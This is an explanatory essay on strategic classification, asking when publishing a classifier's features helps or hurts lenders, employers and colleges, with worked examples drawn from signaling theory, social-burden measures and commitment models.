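# Does publishing a classifier's features to strategic applicants help or hurt the decision maker?

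## What is disclosed, to whom, and how the decision maker's payoff is counted

Lenders, employers, colleges and public agencies often use classifiers to decide whom to accept. A classifier is a rule that takes an applicant's observed attributes (the features) and returns acceptance or rejection. A bank may use income, past arrears and number of credit cards to predict repayment. A software company may filter candidates by degree, test score and contributions to open-source projects. The bank can't observe whether applicants will repay, or the company whether they can program, until after accepting them, so both rely on features that correlated with repayment or good work among earlier applicants.

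Applicants who learn what the rule rewards may change their features to match, so many decision makers keep their rules secret. The Fair Isaac Corporation withholds the exact formula behind its American credit scores, and Google keeps altering a secret ranking algorithm, both to make gaming harder. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) starts from these two cases and asks whether such firms are right to keep their algorithms secret. Most later work builds on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), in which a decision maker publishes a classifier and applicants then alter their features, at a cost, to be classified favorably.

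Decision makers habitually keep their rules secret, but whether they lose anything by disclosing them is less obvious than that habit suggests. This question is separate from whether people have a right to know the rules by which others judge them.

### Four things to publish

A lender that "publishes its rule" may be doing any of four things: naming the features that count, giving their weights (a missed payment might matter three times as much as a high balance), announcing the cut-off score for a loan, or committing to apply the rule as announced even if it later sees that a different rule would pay better. Applicants can use the names to see where effort could help, the weights to see where it helps most, and the cut-off to see whether they are close enough to try. The commitment affects how far they can rely on the rule when deciding whether to spend a year on a course, though it adds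 no detail about the rule itself.

Real disclosures mix these. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, point out that universities in centralised college admissions often publish past cut-off scores. Applicants therefore know last year's cut-off but have to guess this year's. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, model an exam with public topic weights and a pass mark that could lie anywhere in a stated range. They also model an exam with a fixed pass mark and only a range for each topic's weight.

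The effect of disclosure also depends on who receives the information. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) separate three audiences: the people being judged, the wider public, and commercial competitors. Only the people being judged can respond by changing their features. A lender can show its whole formula to an auditor without revealing it to applicants, and it can publish its error rates to everyone, since no applicant can use an error rate to get a loan. Disclosure to competitors raises a separate concern about trade secrets, which is unrelated to gaming. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision makers may cite gaming as an excuse to hide bias or careless design. A firm's preference for secrecy is therefore weak evidence that secrecy improves its decisions. From here on, "publishing" means telling applicants.

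### How applicants respond

A borrower who opens extra credit cards only to lift a score is gaming: the feature changes and the chance of repayment does not. A candidate who practises programming and so passes a coding test is improving, because the feature and the quality behind it rise together. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the distinction exact. Let Y be the quality the decision maker cares about. The improvement that a rule f brings about is

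I(f) = (average Y after applicants adapt to f) − (average Y before).

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, by their definition, it encourages gaming.

Whether applicants improve or merely game the rule depends largely on the kind of feature. A causal feature raises performance, as useful training does, while a correlational feature only predicts it, as wearing glasses might. Miller and colleagues' example shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. Good programmers may tend to have many open-source contributions because contributing builds skill, or because skilled people like to contribute. Records of past hires could look alike in both cases, but publishing the feature would produce better programmers only if contributing builds skill. Otherwise it would just increase the number of contributions. Even a rule built wholly on correlational features can encourage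 improvement, because applicants may raise the underlying skill as well as the visible feature if greater skill makes the feature easier to change.

An outcome is separating or pooling depending on what the decision maker can learn from applicants' choices. If good applicants take a demanding course and others don't, the outcome is separating, and the decision maker can tell the two groups apart. If everybody or nobody takes the course, the outcome is pooling, and the decision maker learns nothing from applicants' choices.

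The last pair, Nash and commitment outcomes, differs in who adjusts to whom. An employer might refit its rule each year to applicants who had adapted to last year's rule. Once neither side can gain by a further change, they have reached a Nash outcome, or fixed point. A college might instead announce that it will give little weight to polished essays, and keep its word even when polish turns out to predict grades. It has chosen its rule first, with the applicants' response in mind, so the result is a commitment outcome (called a Stackelberg outcome in game theory). *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) says that the order in which the parties reveal information determines which notion fits. Commitment can raise the payoff by itself, so if a study lets only the transparent firm commit, a gain it attributes to transparency may be due to commitment.

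### Accuracy and profit

Computer scientists usually measure the decision maker's payoff by accuracy, the share of applicants whom the rule classifies correctly. Hardt and colleagues define the payoff as the probability that the decision, based on an applicant's altered features, matches the true class given by the original features. This definition rules out real improvement by applicants, since nothing they do can change their true class. Shao and colleagues count mistakes over a sequence of applicants, which is much the same measure.

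Wang and colleagues, who work closer to economics, count profit: what the people accepted produce, less what they cost. For a lender, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simple version. A loan of size s at interest rate z, to someone who repays with probability p, has an expected profit of

p·z·s − (1 − p)·s,

and a rejected application counts as zero. The lender should lend whenever p exceeds 1/(1 + z). At 10 per cent interest that means a repayment probability above about 91 per cent.

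Accuracy and profit can move in opposite directions because accuracy gives every error the same weight. At 10 per cent interest, turning away a good borrower forgoes a tenth of the loan, while accepting a bad one loses all of it. Suppose a new policy adds six borrowers with loans of equal size, of whom five repay and one defaults. Correct decisions rise by four, but profit falls by half a loan, because the five repaid loans earn half a loan in interest and the default loses a full loan. The size of the loss from a default can also determine how many applicants a lender should accept. In a lending exercise in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), every method of evaluating the scoring model led to the highest acceptance rate when the lender lost less than 30 per cent of a defaulted loan, and to the lowest when it lost nearly all of it.

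Accuracy over all applicants can also mislead a lender that approves only a few of them. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) compares two scoring models on ten applicants, five of whom repay. The first model has the higher AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen repayer outscores a randomly chosen defaulter), at 0.80 to the second's 0.72. But the lender can fund only three loans, and the first model ranks a defaulter in its top three, while the second model's top three all repay. The first model's higher AUC comes from better ranking further down the list, where this lender makes no loans.

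Publication may also change the applicants themselves. If it leads everyone to acquire a useful skill, the employer may find good and bad candidates harder to tell apart and still earn more, because all of its recruits produce more. Wang and colleagues find conditions under which this happens. The employer would appear to lose in these cases if its payoff were measured only by how well the rule sorts people.

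### The case for secrecy

The standard argument against publication rests on Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in the parental home correlates strongly with success at school, which makes it useful to an admissions office, but books are cheap, and parents who know that the office counts them can buy books nobody will read.

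Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are good and 50 are bad, and that the decision maker gains 1 for each good applicant it accepts and loses 1 for each bad one. Some feature is present in 80 per cent of the good applicants and 20 per cent of the bad. If the feature is secret and applicants don't change it, the decision maker accepts everyone who has it, 40 good and 10 bad, and earns 40 − 10 = 30. It also classifies 80 of the 100 correctly. If it publishes the feature and copying it takes no effort or money, all 100 applicants will have it. Accepting them all then earns 50 − 50 = 0, rejecting them all also earns 0, and half of the decisions are wrong in either case.

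Publication has destroyed the value the feature added, which may be only part of the payoff. With 60 good applicants and 40 bad ones, the decision maker would earn 48 − 8 = 40 by using the secret feature, and could still earn 60 − 40 = 20 after publication by accepting everybody.

Disclosure does hurt the decision maker in the example, but the example was built to produce that loss. Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure can seriously increase gaming: the feature is an imperfect stand-in for quality, applicants can change it, the change is worth making, and the change does not improve the applicants' quality. All four hold in the example, and the third holds for good and bad applicants alike.

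It helps to write the payoff after publication more generally. Let g be the number of good applicants who newly acquire the feature, out of the 10 who lacked it, and b the number of bad ones who do, out of 40. As long as the decision maker goes on accepting everyone with the feature, it earns

30 + g − b.

With free copying, g is 10 and b is 40, which gives the payoff of zero above. But the good applicants who copy help the decision maker, because the secret rule wrongly rejected them. Cofone and Strandburg would not call this gaming, since it corrects a mistake. If copying were costly enough to deter all the bad applicants and none of the good, the payoff would be 40, which is higher than under secrecy. Publication helps the decision maker here whenever more good applicants than bad ones respond to it.

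The decision maker's payoff also changes if the feature is causal, meaning that acquiring it can make a bad applicant good. Suppose everyone ends up with the feature, and k of the 40 bad applicants who acquire it become good. The decision maker then accepts 50 + k good applicants and 50 − k bad ones and earns 2k, so publication beats secrecy once k reaches 16. The decision maker may also have a second feature to use, and good applicants who can no longer stand out on the first may work harder on the second. Or it may be able to commit to a rule that makes copying less worthwhile.

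The figure of 30 for secrecy is also open to doubt, because it assumes that applicants don't manipulate the secret feature. Hardt and colleagues caution that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in Germany in which volunteers pooled their data to try to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. If every applicant in the example had already guessed the feature, publishing it would not reduce the decision maker's payoff.

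### Which situations the studies compare

Studies of disclosure often seem to contradict one another, and much of the disagreement arises because they compare the published rule with different alternatives.

| Study | First situation | Second situation | Payoff counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Applicants ignore the secret correlational feature | Applicants know it and all copy it | Profit |
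| Ghalme and colleagues | Applicants guess the rule from examples | Applicants know the same rule | Classification error |
| Shao and colleagues | Applicants infer the current rule from past ones | Applicants know the current rule | Number of mistakes |
| Hikri and Rosenfeld | Applicants know a set or range that contains the rule | Applicants know the exact rule, or nothing | Accuracy |
| Hardt and colleagues | Applicants game a standard rule | Applicants game a rule chosen with their response in mind | Accuracy |

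The word "opaque" has different meanings in different papers. Wang and colleagues use it to mean that applicants do nothing about the hidden feature, because there are so many candidates for it that trying any one is hardly worth the trouble. Ghalme and colleagues use it to mean that applicants study the outcomes of people they know and act on a guess that may be wrong. Secrecy has its full value to the decision maker under the first assumption, but under the second, applicants' wrong guesses reduce the decision maker's payoff. In the numerical example, publication lowers that payoff by 30 if applicants would otherwise ignore the hidden feature, and by nothing if they would have guessed it correctly. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what applicants do when the feature is hidden.

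The studies also differ in whether the decision maker may choose a new rule when it switches between hiding and publishing its rule. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error under a hidden rule minus the error when the same rule is public. That rule is designed to withstand informed applicants, so a firm relying on secrecy might never have picked it. They acknowledge that the price can be negative, and that a firm with a naive hidden rule can sometimes do better than one with the best public rule. Wang and colleagues let the firm choose a new rule in each case. Their transparent firm could plausibly commit to its rule first, but they use the Nash outcome in both cases, so none of the gain they find comes from moving first.

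Whether publishing helps an actual decision maker therefore depends largely on what its applicants do while the rule is secret. A lender can hardly assume that borrowers ignore a hidden scoring formula, because advice on raising a credit score is widely available online. An employer whose filter uses one obscure feature among thousands can more reasonably assume that applicants ignore it, at least until the feature leaks.

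## Costly signals that produce nothing

In the earlier example, publication raised profit when copying cost enough to deter bad applicants but not good ones. The same can happen with a useless feature that nobody would otherwise have and that gives the decision maker no information while it stays secret. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The paper divides an applicant's visible attributes into indices, which applicants can't alter (age, or an old criminal record), and signals, which they can alter at some cost. Nobody can game an index, so the argument over disclosure is about signals.

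### Spence's job market

Spence's main example has two groups of workers. Group I members produce 1 for an employer, and Group II members produce 2. The employer can't tell them apart when it hires, but it can see how much education each worker has. Education adds nothing to output in this example, so it is a money-burning signal. Getting y units of education costs a Group I member y and a Group II member y/2, counting time and tedium as well as money.

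Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least y\* of education produce 2 and all others produce 1, and sets wages to match. Nobody will then choose an amount between zero and y\*, which would cost something and earn nothing extra, and nobody will go beyond y\*. Members of Group I stay at zero if

1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1,

and members of Group II go up to y\* if

2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2.

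Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. What the employer later learns about its recruits confirms its belief, so it has no reason to change the rule, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If a unit of education costs the two groups a₁ and a₂, the requirements that separate them range from 1/a₁ to 1/a₂. This range narrows as the costs approach each other and vanishes when they are equal.

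Economists call this cost pattern single crossing, meaning that each extra unit of the signal costs the better type less. On a graph of wages against education, a curve joining the combinations that one type likes equally well crosses the other type's curve only once. Single crossing is necessary for such a signal to inform the employer, but not sufficient. If schools offered only 1 or 3 units of education, one unit would be too little to set Group II apart, and three would cost its members more than they gained.

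The model does not determine which requirement in the range the employer will use. Spence shows that an employer could end up requiring 1.1 units of men and 1.9 of women, even though the two sexes have the same abilities and the same costs. Workers can also end up in a pooling outcome, where everybody acquires a little useless education because the employer would assume that anyone without it belongs to Group I. If Groups I and II are the same size, this can happen at any requirement below 0.5.

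### Why Spence's employer gains nothing

Spence assumes that the employer pays each worker the output it expects from someone with that education. If the two groups are equal in size and there is no signal, it pays everyone 1.5, which is the average output. If education separates the groups, it pays workers in one group 1 and workers in the other 2, which is what they produce, so its profit is zero in both cases.

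Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* (2005) derives this from competition. Two employers bid for one worker, and if either offers less than the worker is known to produce, the other can outbid it. The worker therefore gets the full value of the information. Even able workers may not gain from the signal, though. In Spence's example with equal groups, a member of Group II, the abler group, keeps 2 − y\*/2, which is always below the 1.5 that everyone earned without the signal. Members of Group II can gain only if they are a minority, because otherwise the average wage they give up is too high.

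Rasmusen also notes that knowing who is talented has no social value in this model, because employers would hire every worker for the same task anyway. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separates the case in which firms want all workers, at different wages, from the case in which low-ability workers would cause a loss even if they worked for nothing.

A signal can change the decision maker's payoff only if the market differs from Spence's in two ways. Competition must not bid the wage up to the worker's full value, and the decision maker must prefer to turn some applicants away, because they bring losses or because places are short. A college with a set fee meets both conditions, as does a lender that charges all its borrowers the same rate.

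### A useless test

Suppose a job at a fixed wage is worth 10 to every applicant. There are 100 applicants. Fifty are able, and each would bring the employer a profit of 1. Each of the other 50 would bring a loss of 1. The employer can set a test that teaches nothing and has no bearing on the work. A test of length t costs an able applicant 4t to pass and any other applicant 8t.

If the employer keeps the test's role secret, nobody takes the test, because it is otherwise useless. All 100 applicants then look alike, and the employer earns 50 − 50 = 0 by accepting them all and 0 by rejecting them all.

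Suppose the employer now announces that it will accept only applicants who pass the test. The others stay away if 8t > 10, so the test must be longer than 1.25. The able take it if 4t < 10, so it must be shorter than 2.5. At a length of 1.5, the test's burden is 6 for the able and 12 for the others, while the job is worth 10 to each. The employer accepts the 50 able applicants, and its profit rises from 0 to 50. Secrecy would not have helped the employer in this case, since applicants produce the signal only if they know it counts.

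The employer earns 50 at every test length in the range, but each able applicant spends little more than 5 on the shortest test and nearly 10 on the longest. Spence makes the same point about education, where a higher requirement uses up more resources without improving the sorting. Together, the able applicants spend 250 even on the shortest workable test, which is five times the employer's profit if both are in the same money. The employer bears none of this expense, so it has no reason of its own to keep the test short.

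Whether applicants as a group lose depends on what the employer would have done without the test. With 60 able applicants and 40 others, it would have hired everybody and earned 20. Publishing the test raises its profit to 60 but leaves every applicant worse off. The able applicants each lose 4t because they must now pass the test to get a job they would have had anyway, and the others lose the job. With 40 able applicants and 60 others, the employer would have hired nobody. Publishing the test then earns it 40, each able applicant gains 10 − 4t, and the others lose nothing.

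The mix also affects how far applicants have to trust the announcement. If the employer would otherwise hire nobody, it will accept anyone who passes, because the test is worth taking only for able applicants. If it would otherwise hire everybody, applicants could all skip the test, and by rejecting them the employer would lose the 20 it could earn by hiring them all. Publication works in that case only if applicants believe that the employer will apply the rule. Once the able applicants take the test and the others skip it, the employer has no reason to depart from the rule. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that under Spence's cost pattern a Nash outcome can already match every applicant correctly, so committing to some other rule could not improve accuracy.

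### Fees in place of wasted effort

Camboni and colleagues study signals designed for profit. In their model, schools choose a fee and how much of a student's effort employers can see. When low-ability workers would harm a firm, a school with no rivals enrols only high-ability students, with almost no wasted effort.

For example, if everyone who takes the useless test pays a fee of 9, the job is worth only 1 more than the fee, so any test length between 0.125 and 0.25 separates the applicants. An able applicant then wastes between 0.5 and 1 on the test, compared with at least 5 before. The fee isn't wasted, because someone receives it. In the model, the school does, since competing firms still pay workers their full value and make no profit. An employer that ran its own test and paid a fixed wage could keep the fee itself.

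Competition between schools brings back the wasted effort. It lowers fees, which makes credentials more attractive to weak students, so schools compete for able students by letting them distinguish themselves through harder work. In the outcome that Camboni and colleagues consider most robust, able students exert the least effort that weak students won't match, which is the bottom of Spence's range. The paper cites a count of more than a million distinct credentials in the United States, so competition is probably the more realistic case there. Even a school with no rivals may lower its fee when students can't borrow, which fills more places but admits weak students along with able ones.

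### When costs don't follow quality

If a test of length t costs every applicant 4t, all 100 take it when t is below 2.5 and none do when t is above 2.5. The employer earns 0 in both cases, so the 4t that each applicant spends on the shorter test doesn't benefit the employer.

Better applicants may also have a cost advantage over only part of the range of signal levels. *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2021) studies signals for which the indifference curves of two types cross twice. Types below some threshold still reveal themselves, but above it, pairs of better and worse types choose the same action. Such a signal might be enough for an employer to screen out the weakest applicants, but it would not identify the very best.

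Probably a more common difficulty is that people differ in gaming skill as well as in quality. Suppose half of the able applicants and half of the others have had coaching that cuts their cost to t, whatever their ability. At length 1.5, all 50 able applicants and the 25 coached others now take the test, and profit drops from 50 to 25. If the employer lengthens the test to 3, the coached others still take it, but the 25 able applicants without coaching drop out because it would cost them 12. That leaves 25 of each kind, the same mix as in the full applicant pool, so the test now separates applicants only by coaching and profit falls to zero.

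Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, present a general model of this problem. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. The observer wants to know the natural action but sees only the action the person actually takes. Frankel and Kartik find that as the incentive to take higher actions grows, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

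Suppose Ana's ordinary habits give her a credit score of 700, and she never tries to improve it. Ben's habits give him a score of 660, but he knows some tricks for raising it. If only a small loan depends on the score, Ben may add 5 points, and the lender can still tell the two apart. If a mortgage depends on it, he adds 40 and their scores are the same. The more applicants have to gain, the more their scores differ because of effort and skill at raising them, and the less a lender can learn about their ordinary habits from a high score.

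Publishing a rule has an effect similar to raising the stakes, because borrowers who don't know what counts have no reason to move away from their natural action. The model also implies that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If landlords began to consult a credit score that only lenders had used, borrowers would have more reason to try to raise it, and lenders might learn less from it.

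### Cover letters after the cost of writing fell

Freelancers who bid for work online have long had reason to tailor each proposal to the job. Employers never needed to publish this feature, since applicants could work out that it counted. Tailoring also took time until recently. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured its value for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before large language models were widely used, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less. Bids in this market ranged from $30 to $250. Using a model that assumes effort is easier for able workers, they estimate the correlation between tailoring and ability at about 0.55. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the chosen worker would complete the job.

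*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers responded after the platform gave workers on some membership plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter at a click. The tool was introduced in April 2023, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Tailoring rose most among workers who had previously tailored their letters least. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and by more among experienced employers, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent. Employers had shifted towards reputation, which was harder to fake, and this probably favours established workers over newcomers.

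A signal can still work after its cost falls. If both costs in the useless test were halved, to 2t and 4t, the employer could restore them by doubling the test's length. This works only if a cost gap between good and bad applicants remains and the employer can demand more of the signal, which is hard with a letter because there is a limit to how well anyone can tailor one. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that access to AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with those of non-experts. In the paper's experiments with job applications and start-up pitches, evaluators became 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School.

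In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the freelance market with no written signals, employers' surplus rose slightly, by less than 1 per cent, even though sorting got worse. The ablest fifth of workers got 19 per cent fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14 per cent more. Workers on the platform set their own price, and when they could no longer compete on their letters they competed harder on wages, which fell by 5 per cent. Workers' surplus fell by 4 per cent. These results come from a model, and Cui and colleagues found no evidence that actual wages, hiring or job completion changed in the five months after the tool appeared. Still, the simulation agrees with Spence's model on the main point, that flexible wages can keep the employer's payoff nearly unchanged when a signal is lost or gained, a protection that a college or a lender with fixed terms does not have.

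### Profit under each cost pattern

Publishing the useless test could not lower the employer's profit, because nobody took the test while it was secret and so the employer had learned nothing from it. But some applicants already have many other unproductive features for their own reasons. Such a feature can be informative while it is secret, and publishing it can take that benefit away. The feature in the earlier example, which earned the decision maker 30 in secret, is one of these. The table compares the two cases, each with 50 good and 50 bad applicants and a decision maker that continues to accept everyone who has the feature.

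| Who finds the feature worth acquiring once it is public | Profit before and after, if nobody had it at first | Profit before and after, if 40 good and 10 bad applicants had it |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants only | 0, then 50 | 30, then 40 |
| Nobody | 0, then 0 | 30, then 30 |
| Half of each group, by gaming skill | 0, then 0 | 30, then 15 |
| Everybody | 0, then 0 | 30, then 0 |

Publishing a feature helps the decision maker only when the cost of acquiring it is low enough for good applicants and too high for most bad ones. Publication changes nothing when the cost is too high for everyone. Spence gives the example of owning a house. A borrower could buy one to impress a lender, but it would cost far more than the loan is worth, so the lender can treat ownership much like an index and disclose that it counts with little risk. Publication hurts when bad applicants can also acquire a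 feature that was informative while secret, either because it costs everyone little or because they have a gaming skill unrelated to quality.

Applicants who acquire the feature pay for it in every case. When publication sorts applicants well, the good ones who lacked the feature pay, all 50 in the middle column of the table but only 10 in the right-hand column. When everybody can afford the feature, bad applicants pay too, and the decision maker either gains nothing from the spending or loses the 30 it was earning before.

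## The advantage of committing to a rule first

A decision maker that expects gaming can allow for it when setting its rule. Suppose a college scores applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those with a true score of 50 or more are qualified. Anyone can add up to 10 points by gaming, and will if that is enough to get in.

If the college publishes a bar of 50, applicants with true scores between 40 and 50 raise their scores to 50 and get in, so the college misclassifies 10 per cent of all applicants. If it publishes a bar of 60, nobody with a true score below 50 can reach it and everybody else can, so the college makes no mistakes. That is as accurate as a secret bar of 50 that nobody gamed. Applicants have to know about the raised bar, though, because someone with a true score of 55 who thought 50 was enough wouldn't raise their score, and the college would wrongly reject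 them.

This is a simple case of the robust classifier that Hardt and colleagues propose. In their model, acceptance is worth 2 more to an applicant than rejection, so applicants will make any change that costs less than 2. (At 0.2 per point, that allows the 10 points in the example.) Their main result covers separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Here x is the applicant's true set of features and y is the set they present. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays only for the other 50, and a family that already has 100 pays nothing. With costs like these, an optimal rule for the decision maker is to accept everyone whose presented features have a value c₂(y) above some threshold. The decision maker only has to choose the threshold, which it can do by checking candidate thresholds against past cases.

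Now suppose that a college uses several features, and that applicants can let one slip and raise another at no net cost. If the college accepts one combination of features, it in effect accepts every combination that costs the same, because applicants can switch freely between them. The best rule therefore weights each feature by the cost of changing it, and how well the features predict success affects only the threshold. Free switching is a strong assumption. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

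They also tried their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half of the tips were spam. They set how burdensome it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. Adding words was a small burden, for instance, while removing a link was a large one because the link was often the purpose of the message. They calculated how spammers would respond to each classifier. The robust classifier beat a standard one even with a small amount of gaming, and even when its assumptions about these burdens were partly wrong. But the spammers' responses were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether real spammers would respond this way.

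### Who pays for the extra accuracy

The college gets its perfect record at the expense of applicants with true scores between 50 and 60, who are qualified and now have to climb. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over all qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted:

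B(f) = E[least cost of being accepted by f | qualified].

With a bar of 50, the burden is zero. With a bar of 60, a fifth of the qualified applicants have to raise their scores, by 5 points on average, so the burden is 1 point per qualified applicant. For any bar b between 50 and 60, the college misclassifies 60 − b per cent of applicants and the burden is (b − 50)²/100 points. A bar of 55 therefore produces half as many errors as a bar of 50 and a quarter of the burden of a bar of 60.

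Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy conflicts with keeping the burden on applicants low whenever looking more likely to succeed takes more effort or money. Any rule that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden, and the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any that a sensible decision maker would consider. They recommend that institutions usually choose a rule between these two.

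The burden can also fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each point is equally hard for everyone to gain, a higher cut-off therefore adds more to the average burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. Measures of the decision maker's accuracy don't include this burden. The decision maker could still do worse if the burden deterred qualified people from applying, a possibility that Milli and colleagues raise but leave out of their accuracy results.

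### When some applicants can climb further than others

Raising the bar worked because every applicant could add the same number of points. Suppose instead that half of the applicants can add 20 points and the other half none, whatever their true scores, so the average gain is still 10. With a bar of 50, the college wrongly accepts gamers with true scores between 30 and 50, who are 10 per cent of all applicants. With a bar of 60, it wrongly accepts gamers between 40 and 50 and wrongly rejects non-gamers between 50 and 60, who together are also 10 per cent. With a bar of 70, it accepts no unqualified gamers but rejects every non-gamer between 50 and 70, who are again 10 per cent. Each increase keeps out some unqualified gamers but rejects equally many qualified applicants who couldn't game.

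Frankel and Kartik study what a decision maker can do about this in their 2021 paper. Their decision maker chooses an amount, such as the size of a credit line, instead of accepting or rejecting. As in their earlier model, each applicant has a natural action η (here, an ungamed credit score) and a gaming ability γ. The lender sees only the actual score x and sets the credit line at

y = βx + β₀,

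where β is the weight on the score. It wants y to be as close as possible to η, and its loss is the average of (y − η)².

Every applicant wants a larger credit line. Moving the score from η to x costs an applicant (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is for everyone to manipulate. One more point on the score adds β to the credit line, so applicants climb until another point would cost them β as well. This happens when (x − η)/(mγ) = β, which gives

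x = η + mβγ.

The higher the weight, the more people game, and the more their scores differ because of gaming ability. Substituting this into the lender's rule gives an error of

y − η = mβ²γ − (1 − β)η + β₀.

The constant β₀ can cancel the average error but not the differences between applicants. If η and γ are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m = 1, the lender's loss is

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

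The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between applicants. The second is the loss from rewarding gaming ability. It contains β⁴ because applicants game in proportion to the weight β and the lender then multiplies the gamed score by β, which gives β² before squaring.

Frankel and Kartik also divide the loss into information loss and misallocation loss. Information loss is the error that remains when the lender makes the best linear estimate of η from the gamed scores. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using a weight different from the one in that estimate. When applicants respond to a weight of β, the best estimate uses a weight of 1/(1 + β²), and the information loss is β²/(1 + β²).

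| Rule, known to applicants | Weight β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive rule, fitted to scores nobody has gamed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Commitment | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

The naive lender does no better than one that ignores the score. A lender that keeps refitting its rule to the latest data can settle at the fixed point, β = 1/(1 + β²), where it makes the best linear use of the scores it receives. But a lender that chooses its weight in advance, knowing that applicants will respond, minimises L(β) directly. Its weight is lower than the refitting lender's, and its loss is about 9 per cent smaller.

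Cutting the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces the lender's total loss. Applicants game less, so information loss falls by about 0.0064. Misallocation loss rises by only about 0.0004, because it was at its minimum of zero and a curve is nearly flat at its minimum. Economists call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss. Doubling the cut roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss, so the lender should stop cutting at some point, which here is a weight of 0.590. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between gaming ability and natural action.

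The restraint also saves applicants money. Each spends mβ²γ/2 on gaming, which is about a quarter less under the committed rule than at the fixed point. The raised bar, by contrast, improved accuracy by making qualified applicants spend more.

How much the lender gains from committing depends on how gaming ability varies. If everyone had the same ability, gaming would raise all scores by the same amount, the lender could subtract it, and commitment would add nothing. The gain can be very large when the best gamers have the lowest quality, which is plausible for online sellers who buy fake reviews and also cut corners on their products. In an extreme case of this kind, the committed rule is almost perfect, while the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data. If the decision maker values gaming ability enough in itself, it should give scores more weight than at the fixed point, not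 less. A college might value it this way if students who are good at preparing for tests also do well in its courses. With m = 1 and no correlation, gaming ability would have to make up more than about 38 per cent of the weight in the college's target.

### What publication contributes

All four rules in the table assume that applicants know the weight. If the lender could keep its use of the score secret and applicants ignored the score, x would equal η and a weight of 1 would give zero loss. Publishing the best committed rule would raise the loss to 0.289. Applicants' knowledge therefore hurts the lender in this model, and commitment offsets only a small part of the harm. The lender can gain from publication only if applicants would otherwise have worked out its rule, or something close to it.

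Suppose applicants have worked out the lender's weight and expect the fixed-point value of 0.682. If the lender lowered its weight to 0.590 without telling them, its loss would rise from 0.318 to 0.330, because applicants would game as much as before and the lender would make poorer use of their scores. To gain from a lower weight, the lender has to make applicants aware of it before they act.

Applicants also have to believe that the lender will follow its rule. Publishing the weights helps because applicants can check later decisions against them, but the lender still needs a reason to follow the rule.

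### The temptation to reweight

A lender may have little reason to keep its promise. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.590, their scores are more informative than usual, and the lender would do best to switch to a weight of 0.742. Breaking the promise this way would reduce its loss that year from 0.289 to 0.258.

If applicants adapt a year late, they will respond to the weight of 0.742 in the following year. The lender's best weight is then 0.645, which gives a loss of 0.355. Its total loss over the two years is 0.613, compared with 0.579 if it had kept its promise. If the lender keeps refitting every year, the weight will swing above and below the fixed point and gradually settle there. A patient lender with a reputation to protect should therefore keep its promise, though a manager whose bonus depends on this year's defaults might break it.

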